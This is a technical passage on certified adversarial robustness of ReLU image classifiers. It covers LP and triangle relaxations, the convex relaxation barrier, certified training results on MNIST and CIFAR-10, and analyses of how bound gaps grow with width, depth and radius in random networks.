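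Training on the bound reduced ordinary accuracy slightly on MNIST but more on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format, it raised the ordinary test error from 9.36% to 21.73%. The proved bound was 34.53%.

### When the bounds are close

Wong and Kolter made two comparisons that measure different errors. The first compares the relaxation with the real network, using random networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. They plotted the true outputs and the convex region that encloses them in the relaxation. The region fitted the true set very closely at ε = 0.05, but was looser at 0.1 and much looser at 0.25.

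Even the loose convex regions should be compared with alternatives such as interval bounds. For one of the networks at ε = 0.05, the true range of the first output was 1.81 to 1.85, and the convex region was close to this. Interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide as the true range.

In the second comparison, on the MNIST convolutional network, the backward pass came extremely close to the exact solution of the linear program after robust training, but not with random weights or after ordinary training. The 100% bound for the ordinarily trained network may therefore be partly due to the fixed choice of α, and an exact solver might have proved some of those images robust.

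Robust training seems to help by making neurons stable. In the trained network, a small share of the neurons in each hidden layer were unstable, and about 90% of all neurons in the last hidden layer were always inactive. This stability tightens the bound and reduces the number of passes needed to compute it.

The bound can stay tight even at a large radius, but the network may then be of little use. Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to recognise human activities from sensor data. At ε = 0.25, a single-step attack raised the error to 64.24%, and the proved bound was 64.47%, but the network misclassified 47.66% of the test examples without any attack.

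### Random projections

Wong and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by estimating the sums that are slow to compute exactly. Their method uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If the entries of a vector r are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then a₀·r has a Cauchy distribution with scale ‖a₀‖₁, and the median of its absolute value equals that scale. The method can therefore send a few random vectors through the network and take the median of the absolute results, instead of sending one vector for every pixel. A similar estimate replaces the passes for unstable neurons. For a fixed number of random vectors, the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the network.

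An estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a proof by itself. Wong and colleagues used the estimate for training and computed the exact bound at test time, when the computer doesn't have to store gradients.

On the 2018 MNIST network, ten random vectors were enough to reach a test error comparable to that of exact training. One pass through the data took less than a minute and 700 megabytes of memory. In a separate test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate with random vectors took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million units.

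With 50 random vectors, the small MNIST network reached a proved error of 4.99% at ε = 0.1, compared with 4.48% when trained on the exact bound. A larger network with 28,064 hidden units reached 3.67%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255, a residual network with 107,496 hidden units had a proved error of 46.11%, compared with a previous best of 80%.

A larger network did not always lower the proved error, though. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the proved error was 83.43% for the large convolutional network and 79.25% for the small one. Wong and colleagues attribute such problems to the training objective, which penalises large coefficients so strongly that many filters become zero and much of the network goes unused. They also found that batch normalisation loosened the bounds, because it moves pre-activations closer to zero, where neurons are more likely to be unstable.

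Their lowest error rates came from cascades, in which each new network trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade's prediction comes from the first network that can certify the image. The best cascades reduced the reported error to 3.13% on MNIST and 36.41% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, but these figures are weaker evidence than a proof for a single network. If the first network cannot certify an image but the second can, the first may still certify a nearby image for a different class, so the cascade's prediction can change within the radius.

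### Training networks to be easy to certify

The 2018 work used the same bound for training and for the proof. Most recent methods train with bounds that take little compute, then prove robustness with a slower, tighter verifier based on branch and bound. Papers on these methods report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

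Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared the main training methods on the same seven-layer convolutional network, tuning each method carefully. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the best method reached a certified accuracy of 98.52%, or a proved error of 1.48%. They also tested adversarial training, which trains on images altered by an attack. The resulting network had 98.97% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

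Unstable neurons explain part of the difference. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by adding random noise to images and counting the ReLUs that changed state. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a strong adversarial method.

Interval bounds are the loosest of the common bounds but usually the best for training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one reason with the function max(0, x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a trainable weight. The true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. A common form of bound propagation sets α to 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between its two lines smaller. As w rises past zero, α switches from 0 to 1 and the lower bound drops from 1 to about 0. Training follows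 gradients, which do not reflect this jump. The 2018 choice, α = u/(u − l), changes continuously and avoids this particular problem.

Balauca and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over small random changes to the weights. This raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 95.95% to 97.15% on an MNIST network with about 166,000 parameters, roughly the size of the 2018 network. Interval bounds gave 95.82%. The proved error of 2.85% is about half the 5.82% from 2018, although the stronger verifier may account for some of the improvement. Tight bounds still took too much computation to use in training the seven-layer network, which has 13.3 million parameters.

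Two papers from 2026 start from an adversarially trained teacher network and train a student with the same architecture to imitate it, using interval bounds to keep the student easy to certify. In De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the student imitates the teacher's internal features. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The two networks have the same number of neurons, so the difference comes entirely from their weights. The student's gain came with lower ordinary accuracy, 81.55% against the teacher's 88.23%.

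In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead trained the student to match the teacher's class probabilities. Their certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 was 98.53%, one more image in 10,000 than the best result in the earlier benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% and an ordinary accuracy of 79.21%, compared with 53.89% and 68.28% for the single residual network from 2018.

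Progress has been much slower at the larger radius of 8/255. Melis and colleagues certified 35.84% of the images, only about half a percentage point more than plain interval training in the same comparison. Their network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 53.69%, while Mao and colleagues report 91.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. A network without ReLUs, designed so that its output cannot change faster than its input, certified 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

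## Solving every linear program exactly: a 22 CPU-year experiment

The 2018 bounds came from a single feasible point of the dual, so they could be loose because of the choice of that point or because of the triangles. Separating the two effects requires solving the linear programs exactly. Salman and colleagues did this in 2019 for dozens of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions improved the bounds, but a large gap remained on most networks.

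### Three procedures

They compared three procedures that use the same triangles but solve different numbers of programs:

- LP-GREEDY uses no solver. It computes the intermediate bounds and the margins with the backward pass of Wong and Kolter.
- LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from the same backward pass, then solves the linear programs for the margins exactly.
- LP-ALL solves linear programs for the intermediate bounds, one layer at a time, and then for the margins.

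In theory, LP-ALL is at least as tight as LP-LAST, which is at least as tight as LP-GREEDY. Salman and colleagues also ran the projected gradient descent attack to bound the true answer from the other side. On small networks, they added the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour limit.

The first experiment bounded the error on the MNIST test set at a fixed radius. The second used ten images and searched for the largest radius at which each procedure could prove robustness. The networks were trained normally, adversarially or on the 2018 bound.

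### The number of programs

LP-ALL is slow mainly because it needs so many programs. Salman and colleagues give a rough estimate for a network with 10,000 neurons. At one program per neuron, ten images need 100,000 programs. If each program takes ten seconds, the total is a million seconds, or more than 11 days. The actual count could be up to twice as high, because a neuron can need two programs.

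The networks they tested included the 2018 MNIST network, whose linear programs can be counted more carefully. Of its 4,804 ReLUs, 3,136 are in the first layer, where simple arithmetic gives the best possible bounds. The other 1,668 need two programs each, or 3,336 in total, and the margins need nine more. At ten seconds per program, one image takes a little over nine hours. LP-LAST would need only the nine margin programs, which take a minute and a half.

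These counts are for a single radius. Changing the radius changes the first-layer ranges and therefore the later triangles, so a search over radii has to solve all the programs again for each one. Trying five radii on one image would take nearly two days on one machine.

Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs within each layer in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, each with two virtual processors and 7 gigabytes of memory. They used ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they found for these programs. The study took about 100 million jobs, averaging roughly seven seconds each. A scheduling delay of one second per job would have added more than three years of machine time.

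The average time per program increased with the width and depth of the network, and from layer to layer as the programs grew. A larger network also needs more programs.

Linear programs took longer to solve for robustly trained networks than for ordinary ones. Mixed-integer programming is faster on robustly trained networks, because they have fewer unstable neurons to decide. Salman and colleagues suggest that the slower solves may be due to their own code, which did not use stable neurons to simplify the programs. The reported times are therefore probably longer than necessary, but this should not affect the bounds.

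*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) states that solving a linear program for every neuron is usually impractical. Training on the resulting bounds would take even more computation because it would require differentiating through the solver.

### Why a better solver cannot pass the limit

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed a verification method that keeps the exact ReLUs instead of relaxing them to triangles. It attaches a multiplier to each equation of the network and computes a dual bound directly from the original nonconvex problem. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from this method is exactly the same as the linear program's, provided that both methods use the same intermediate bounds.

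For ReLU networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. Multiply each equation by its multiplier, add the results to the margin, and stop enforcing the equations. Minimising this new expression gives a valid lower bound on the margin for any choice of multipliers.
2. Without the equations, nothing connects the neurons to each other. The minimisation splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph between l and u.
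3. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing that set. For the ReLU's graph, this region is the triangle. Replacing the exact ReLU with the triangle therefore changes nothing.
4. The two duals agree for every choice of multipliers, so their best values are equal. The best value of the linear program's dual is the minimum of the program itself.

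The three-neuron network from earlier shows how this happens. At ε = 1, the true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 4, and the linear program gives 4.5. Now keep the exact ReLUs and give the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 a multiplier of ¾ each. The expression to maximise becomes

(h₁ − ¾z₁) + (h₂ − ¾z₂) + 1.5x₁ + 1.5.

Each pre-activation ranges from −1 to 3. With the exact ReLU, h − ¾z equals 0 at z = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at both ends of the range. The bound is therefore 0.75 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, the same as the linear program's, and no other multipliers give a lower value. The ReLUs are exact, but the bound now uses the worst value of z for each neuron separately, without regard to the input or the other neuron.

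The theorems also cover other activations, including the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and max pooling over windows that don't overlap. For curved activations, step 4 needs a separate proof because the standard theorem requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Such a point may not exist, for example when the intermediate bounds are loose.

Salman and colleagues call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. Interval bounds, bound propagation and the 2018 dual method are all subject to it, so a better solver can only reach the limit faster. LP-ALL attains the limit because it also computes the tightest intermediate bounds that a layer-by-layer relaxation can provide. The barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxations or to relaxations that treat a ReLU together with its weighted sum.

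### Error bounds at a fixed radius

The theorems do not determine how far the limit lies from the truth. Salman and colleagues measured this gap on the MNIST test set with small fully connected networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each image needs 200 linear programs for the second layer and nine for the margins, so the 10,000 test images need about 2.1 million programs at a single radius.

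The table shows some of the results. The exact verifier sometimes ran out of time, so its column gives the range in which the true error must lie.

| Hidden layers and training | ε | Error without attack | Error under attack | Exact verifier | LP-ALL bound | LP-GREEDY bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
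| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| 2 × 100, adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| 2 × 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 × 500, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 × 100, on the bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| 2 × 100, on the bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

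At ε = 0.02, solving every program lowered the error bound for the ordinary network from 35.11% to 26.41%. The true error is at most 13.48%, so exact solving removed only 35% to 40% of the looseness, and the rest comes from the relaxation.

Only the three ordinary rows show the effect of the radius on its own, because they describe the same network, whereas each of the other networks was trained for the radius in its row. At 0.02, the LP-ALL bound exceeds the true error by between 12.9 and 16.3 percentage points. At 0.03, the excess is between 17.0 and 45.3 points, so the bound became looser. At 0.05, the excess is between 3.9 and 44.6 points. The exact verifier left many images undecided at this radius, and the LP-ALL bound was already close to 100%, so the percentages no longer show whether the relaxation became looser.

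In the network with a single hidden layer, the intermediate bounds are exact because every hidden neuron is in the first layer. The LP-ALL bound is still at least 29 points too high. Since the intermediate bounds cannot be improved, all the looseness comes from applying a separate triangle to each neuron.

Training on the bound nearly eliminates the gap. At ε = 0.1, LP-ALL is less than three points above the true error, and the exact verifier finished within its time limit. At 0.3, the difference is 0.32 points, although that network misclassifies 39% of the images even without an attack.

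### The effect of width

For larger networks, Salman and colleagues compared radii instead of errors. For each of ten images, they searched for the largest radius that each procedure could prove and the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. They report the gap between the two as a percentage of the attack radius. The attack radius is twice the proved radius at a gap of 50%, and five times at a gap of 80%.

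The results on the 2018 MNIST network show how little the extra computation achieves. After ordinary training, LP-GREEDY proved an average radius of 0.0150. Solving the linear programs exactly for the margins raised this to 0.0163, and doing so for all the bounds raised it to 0.0189. The attack needed an average radius of 0.0527 to succeed. The median gap fell from 69% to 61%, which required solving thousands of programs per image for each radius tried.

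To study width, they used convolutional networks with two convolutional layers and multiplied the number of filters and fully connected neurons by 1, 2, 4 or 8. The largest version has roughly 10,000 ReLUs. These are the LP-ALL results on MNIST, with mean radii for ordinary training and median gaps for all three kinds of training:

| Width factor | Proved radius, ordinary | Attack radius, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarial | Gap, trained on the bound |
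|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0169 | 0.0396 | 52.66% | 37.58% | 30.59% |
| 2 | 0.0168 | 0.0440 | 60.42% | 41.98% | 21.03% |
| 4 | 0.0165 | 0.0472 | 63.06% | 55.17% | 29.34% |
| 8 | 0.0134 | 0.0478 | 69.36% | 55.57% | no result |

With ordinary training, the gap grows at every step. From factor 1 to factor 4, the average proved radius barely changes, while the attack radius rises by almost a fifth. Wider networks may really be more robust in a way the relaxation fails to prove, or they may just be harder to attack. From factor 4 to factor 8, the attack radius hardly changes and the proved radius falls by 19%, which is clearer evidence that the relaxation itself gets worse.

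The gap is an overestimate because the true radius can be smaller than the one at which the attack succeeds. On the small fully connected networks trained on the bound, where the exact answer is known, the attack missed between one and three percentage points of the true error. This suggests that the attack's misses account for only a small part of the gap, but there were no exact results to check this against on the convolutional networks.

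On CIFAR-10, the gap for ordinary networks rose from 39.39% at width factor 1 to 52.46% at factor 2, then fell to 33.03% at factor 4. The attack radius also rose and then fell, from 0.0146 to 0.0222 to 0.0110. Networks that withstand larger changes are tested at larger radii, where the triangles are bigger, so differences in robustness may hide any effect of width. With only ten images per network, much of the variation could also be due to chance.

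Training on the bound also does not always produce a small gap. On CIFAR-10, the gap for the architecture with 16 and 32 filters was 44.23% after ordinary training and 43.13% after training on the bound. On MNIST, training on the bound reduced it from 61.40% to 26.21%. The CIFAR-10 network was trained for a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, but its average proved radius was 0.078. The comparison therefore measures the relaxation at radii far larger than the one for which training had tightened it.

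Networks with random weights also had large gaps. On MNIST, the gap was 62.16%, 68.42% and 75.45% at width factors 1, 2 and 4. So the relaxation can be loose, and get looser with width, even without training.

The search was too coarse to show small differences. For LP-LAST and LP-ALL, it stopped once the radius was known to within a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius. On three MNIST networks trained on the bound, both procedures gave an average radius exactly 5% above that of LP-GREEDY, so they may appear tied only because of the size of the last search step. For one random network, LP-LAST gave a slightly smaller radius than LP-GREEDY, which should be impossible in theory, but the difference is smaller than the tolerance. This imprecision matters little for gaps of 50% or more.

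### The effect of depth

The deeper convolutional networks have either one or two layers with eight filters, followed by the same number of layers with 16 filters. Salman and colleagues also tested fully connected networks with two or nine hidden layers. The columns have the same meaning as in the width table:

| MNIST network | Proved radius, ordinary | Attack radius, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarial | Gap, trained on the bound |
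|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutional layers | 0.0196 | 0.0448 | 55.44% | 35.93% | 18.20% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 78.65% | 36.32% | no result |
| 2 × 100, fully connected | 0.0158 | 0.0281 | 45.56% | 33.04% | 21.26% |
| 9 × 100, fully connected | 0.0142 | 0.0314 | 57.03% | 63.96% | 26.28% |
| 9 × 500, fully connected | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 63.14% | 79.05% | no result |

Doubling the number of convolutional layers cut the proved radius of the ordinary network by more than half, while the attack radius fell by only 3%. This is the strongest sign in the study that depth loosens the bounds. However, the deeper network also has twice as many neurons in its fully connected hidden layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

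With adversarial training, the gap was about 36% for both convolutional networks, but in the fully connected ones it nearly doubled from two layers to nine. On MNIST, training on the bound gave the smallest gap wherever a result is available, but on CIFAR-10 it did so for only one of four architectures. The MNIST results for training on the bound omit the four-layer convolutional network, the nine-layer network with 500 neurons per layer and the widest convolutional network, so the study does not show whether the advantage lasts at the largest sizes.

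### A later run with a commercial solver

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports the closest thing to a replication. Its experiments used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to solve the triangle program for neurons throughout the network, and counted how many images the method could prove robust. They used the first 1,000 test images for each network, except those the network misclassified. The upper limit in the table is the number of images on which an attack failed.

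| Network | ε | Proved by bound propagation | Proved by linear programs | Upper limit | Seconds per image, linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 842 | 50.5 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 911 | 2,824.7 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 242 | 746 | 23.1 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 831 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 482 | 38.1 |

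The small MNIST network took 23 seconds per image, compared with the nine hours estimated above for a similar network. The figures are not directly comparable, since the networks and machines differ and the estimate assumes a round ten seconds per program. But the later code also avoided much of the work. It first tried interval arithmetic and bound propagation on each neuron, and skipped the linear programs if these showed that the neuron was stable. This helped most on the convolutional networks, which had many stable neurons. The code also started each solve from an earlier solution where possible.

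The bounds stayed loose even with the faster procedure. On the small MNIST network, solving the linear programs exactly proved 242 images robust, out of at most 746 that might be. On the fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the method took 47 minutes per image and proved only about a third of the images that might be robust. It did much better on the large convolutional network, which had been trained to make proofs easier, and proved 743 images robust out of at most 831.

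Even "exact" solutions depend on the solver's numerical precision. Very small weights in the convolutional networks made solutions imprecise and sometimes made programs appear to have no feasible point. The experimenters therefore treated weights and bounds below 10⁻⁵ as zero. They acknowledge that this solves an approximation of the original problem, so a strict proof would also have to account for the change.

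The same paper disputes how widely the barrier applies. The barrier limits relaxations that describe a ReLU using only its own pre-activation, but a single-neuron relaxation can be tighter if it also uses the neuron's individual inputs. *(DNN)²* (2026) still describes the barrier as inherent to linear relaxations, but reports that its own, more complex relaxation matches the exact answer in 95% of cases.

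The original finding also held in a broader comparison of more than 20 verification and training methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*). On larger models, linear relaxations usually performed best because exact verifiers were too slow and other methods too loose. The relaxations' bounds were still far from what attacks could achieve.

Li and colleagues also point out that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to prove even a constant fraction of the true robust radius on every network. The gap on other networks can therefore be larger than the factors of up to five measured on MNIST. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) analyses how the gap depends on a network's weights, dimensions and number of layers.

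## Random networks: how the gap grows with radius, input dimension and width

In the experiments on trained networks, the gap usually grew with width and depth, but ten images per network are too few to establish a growth rate. For random weights, a short calculation gives the rate.

Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. Every weight into the hidden layer is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is the sum of the m ReLUs. The input set is a box centred on zero. They used a radius of 1, but the calculation works for any radius ε. They compared the network's true maximum output over the box with the maximum under each relaxation.

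### The linear program's maximum

Each pre-activation adds or subtracts d inputs, so it ranges from −εd to εd. Every neuron is therefore unstable at every radius, and its triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is εd/2. At the centre of the box all the pre-activations are 0, so the program can set all m neurons to εd/2 at once. For every choice of signs, the program then allows an output of εmd/2 where the real network outputs 0.

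The program's maximum is a little higher, because it can also move the input. The slanted lines are h ≤ (z + εd)/2, and adding them up gives

ε(md + |s₁| + … + |s_d|)/2,

where sⱼ is the sum of the m weights on input j. A sum of m random signs has an average absolute value of about 0.8√m, so the maximum is about ε(md/2 + 0.4d√m).

### The true maximum

The real network cannot get close to this value if m and d are large:

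1. A ReLU never increases the absolute value of its input, so the vector of hidden values h is at most as long as the vector of pre-activations z = Wx.
2. The length of z is at most ‖W‖ times the length of x, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The longest x in the box has length ε√d.
3. The sum of m numbers is at most √m times the length of the vector they form.

The output is therefore at most ε√(md)‖W‖. For a large matrix of random signs, ‖W‖ is close to √m + √d, so this bound is about ε(m√d + d√m).

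Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the maximum of their semidefinite relaxation satisfies the same bound. Every ReLU satisfies h² = hz, and the relaxation imposes this equation on its matrix of products. Summing the equation over all neurons bounds the length of the hidden vector in terms of the length of the input. The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately and has no such constraint. Their theorem gives a bound of order m√d + d√m, with an unspecified constant, that fails with probability at most e^−(m+d).

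Two choices of input show that the true maximum is not far below this limit. If each input is ε or −ε, with the same sign as its sⱼ, the pre-activations add up to about 0.8εd√m, and the ReLU outputs add up to at least that much. At a random corner of the box, a typical pre-activation has size ε√d, and the outputs add up to about 0.4εm√d.

These are the approximate values for ε = 1:

| Inputs d | Neurons m | Linear program's maximum | True maximum | Program's maximum divided by true maximum |
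|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5,400 | 800 to 2,000 | 2.7 to 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50.4 million | 0.8 to 2 million | 25 to 63 |
| 784 | 100 | 42,300 | 6,200 to 10,600 | 4.0 to 6.8 |
| 784 | 10,000 | 3.95 million | 112,000 to 358,000 | 11 to 35 |

When m and d both grow from 100 to 10,000, the ratio grows about tenfold, in proportion to the square root of the size. A neuron reaches εd only if every input has the same sign as its weight. The weights of two random neurons agree in sign on only about half of the inputs, so an input that drives one neuron to εd typically gives another a magnitude of about ε√d. The program builds every neuron's triangle for the larger value, εd.

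### Width without a ceiling

With 784 inputs, widening the layer from 10,000 to a million neurons would hardly change the ratio, because both maxima would grow in proportion to m. But the ratio levels off with width only because the example adds all the neurons together. In the real network, a margin has output weights of both signs, so the neurons' contributions largely cancel.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the sensitivity of the true output in that case, meaning its largest possible change per unit of change in the input coordinates. The networks have N neurons per hidden layer, normally distributed weights with variance 2/N, and output weights with variance 1. For a wide network with one hidden layer and no biases, the sensitivity is of order d, whatever the width. The true output over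 the box is therefore at most of order εd.

At the centre of the box, neurons with positive output weights can take the highest values the relaxation allows while the others stay at 0, which gives an output of about 0.22εd√N. The ratio of the linear program's maximum to the true maximum therefore grows at least as fast as √N.

In the 22 CPU-year experiment, the gap grew more slowly than the square root of the width. Quadrupling the width of a random MNIST network multiplied the ratio of the attack radius to the proved radius by about 1.5, not 2. The calculation does not apply directly to these networks, because they were convolutional and the boxes were centred on images.

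A square root of the dimension also appears when the input set is a Euclidean ball instead of a box. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) analyses a layer of n ReLUs over a ball centred on zero. Bound propagation first encloses the ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The resulting bound can be up to √n times as loose as the semidefinite bound.

### The effect of the radius

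If a network has no biases and the input box is centred on zero, the true maximum, the linear program's maximum and the gap between them are all exactly proportional to the radius ε. This is because dividing any point that satisfies the program's constraints at ε = 1 by 100 gives a point that satisfies them at ε = 0.01. The ratio of the two maxima is therefore the same at every radius, so shrinking the box doesn't make the bound relatively tighter.

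A bias or a nonzero centre changes this. A neuron whose pre-activation is c at the centre of the box gets a triangle relaxation only when ε exceeds |c|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

In the first layer of the three-neuron network, the gap is ε − 0.5 once ε exceeds 0.5. Without the bias of 1 in each neuron, the linear program's maximum for h₁ + h₂ would be 3ε and the true maximum 2ε, so the gap would be ε at every radius. The biases keep the gap from opening until ε passes 0.5, but it then grows at the same rate as it would without them.

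In a random network, each neuron becomes unstable at its own threshold. If the weights are still ±1 and the coordinates of the centre come from a standard normal distribution, |c| is typically about √d and ‖w‖₁ is d, so a typical neuron becomes unstable near ε = 1/√d. This is 0.036 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image. With 784 inputs, about 22% of the neurons are unstable at ε = 0.01, 68% at 0.036 and more than 99% at 0.1.

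A wide layer will have some pre-activations close to zero, so its first neuron becomes unstable at a much smaller radius than most of the others. The bound can therefore be slightly loose even at small radii. This fits the small random networks of Wong and Kolter, where the relaxation loosened gradually as the radius grew.

### Weight size and density

In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Cheng Tang worked out how the error depends on a neuron's weights. The network again has one hidden layer without biases, and the centre of the box comes from a standard normal distribution. For a neuron whose weight vector w has length ‖w‖₂, let κ = ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio measures the density of w, and ranges from 1 if only one weight is nonzero to √d if all d weights have the same absolute value.

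The neuron is unstable with probability 2Φ(εκ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Tang proved that the expected error is at least

(Φ(εκ) − ½) ‖w‖₂ (εκ − 1/(εκ)).

This bound grows with the radius, the length of the weight vector and its density. It is positive, and therefore informative, only if ε > 1/κ. For 784 weights of ±1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 34, while the pre-activation can move by 78.4 in each direction.

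Density matters for convolutional networks because their filters are small. A 4 × 4 filter on a black-and-white image has 16 weights, so κ is at most 4 and the bound is positive only for radii above 0.25. For a fully connected neuron with 784 equal-sized weights, the bound is positive for radii above 0.036. Real pixel values are not independent normal variables, so these radii only illustrate the effect of density.

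Tang's result measures the error of a looser relaxation than the linear program. This relaxation encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as in the backward pass of Wong and Kolter, which gives a parallelogram instead of a triangle. The theorem measures the error in the neuron's smallest value, where the lower line falls below zero. The triangle gets this value exactly right because it includes the constraint h ≥ 0. However, the vertical distance between the two lines, −ul/(u − l), equals the triangle's peak height, so the formula also gives a lower bound on the triangle's expected height.

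Tang's results for several layers are also about the parallelogram. The general result is that the error is at most the sum of the parallelograms' heights, each multiplied by the absolute value of the coefficient that carries it to the output. The other results are for special networks, with intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic.

If no weight is negative and there are no biases, every neuron after the first layer receives non-negative inputs and is stable, so only the first layer contributes an error. With d neurons in every layer and all weights equal to d⁻ᵖ, each later layer multiplies that error by d¹⁻ᵖ. For d = 100, the factor is 10 if p = ½ and 1/10 if p = 3/2. Tang describes this as a phase transition, since the error either explodes or vanishes with depth. But each layer multiplies the network's output by the same factor, so the error relative to the output doesn't change with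 depth. The triangle relaxation has no error for these minima.

Tang also constructed networks in which tracing a bound back through more layers loosens it by any chosen amount. This is possible because the parallelogram allows negative values of h, which both interval arithmetic and the linear program rule out.

### The effect of depth

The published growth rates for deep random networks apply to interval bounds, not the triangle relaxation. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) derives the expected growth per layer. For a neuron with n inputs, interval arithmetic multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute weight and sums the results, and a ReLU halves the width on average. Each layer therefore multiplies the interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. For a common default initialisation, this factor is √n/4, or 45 for a layer with 32,768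 inputs. In *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019), the interval bounds for random networks with four hidden layers of 100 neurons were too loose to plot next to the sampled outputs.

Smaller initial weights can keep the interval width constant from layer to layer, and the 2021 paper proposes them as a better starting point for training. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) points out that rescaling the weights shrinks the true range and the bounds by the same factor, so the bounds are no tighter relative to the true range. It studies the ratio of the true width to the interval width, which is about √(π/2n) in a random network with two linear layers and n neurons between them, or 0.056 for n = 500. The ratio falls exponentially as layers are added.

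The proof for many layers covers networks without ReLUs, and the extension to ReLU networks covers only two layers. A linear program is exact on a purely linear network of any depth, so the many-layer theorem gives no information about the triangle relaxation.

However, the calculation at the centre of the box extends to deeper networks. Suppose the network has no biases, N neurons per layer and normally distributed weights of variance 2/N, and the box is centred on zero. Suppose also that the program's bounds for one layer are at least as wide as −r to r.

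1. At x = 0, the program can keep all earlier layers at 0 and still raise any neuron in this layer to r/2.
2. To maximise a neuron in the next layer, it can raise the neurons with positive weights and leave the rest at 0. To minimise it, it can do the reverse.
3. The positive weights of a neuron add up to about 0.56√N, and so do the absolute values of the negative ones. The next layer's bounds are therefore at least as wide as about −0.28√N r to 0.28√N r.

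This growth occurs even if linear programs compute all the intermediate bounds. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the bounds widen by a factor of at least about 9 at every layer. Interval arithmetic widens them by a factor of about 18, so in this setting linear programming reduces the growth per layer by at most a factor of two.

The real network's range barely grows with depth. For L hidden layers, Dirksen and colleagues found a sensitivity of order d√(ln(eL)), where e ≈ 2.718. Apart from constant factors, going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this by 1.8, so the ratio of the program's range to the true range grows exponentially with depth. Their proof requires the width to grow slightly faster than dL⁶, so it applies only to networks that are extremely wide for their depth. For common types of random biases, they proved that the sensitivity grows no faster than the square root of the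 depth, but the calculation for the linear program no longer applies because biases can make neurons stable.

### Random and trained weights

A bias-free network with a box centred on zero is close to the worst case for the triangle relaxation, because every neuron is unstable and has a symmetric range. A box around a real image is not centred on zero, and training changes the thresholds and the correlations between neurons.

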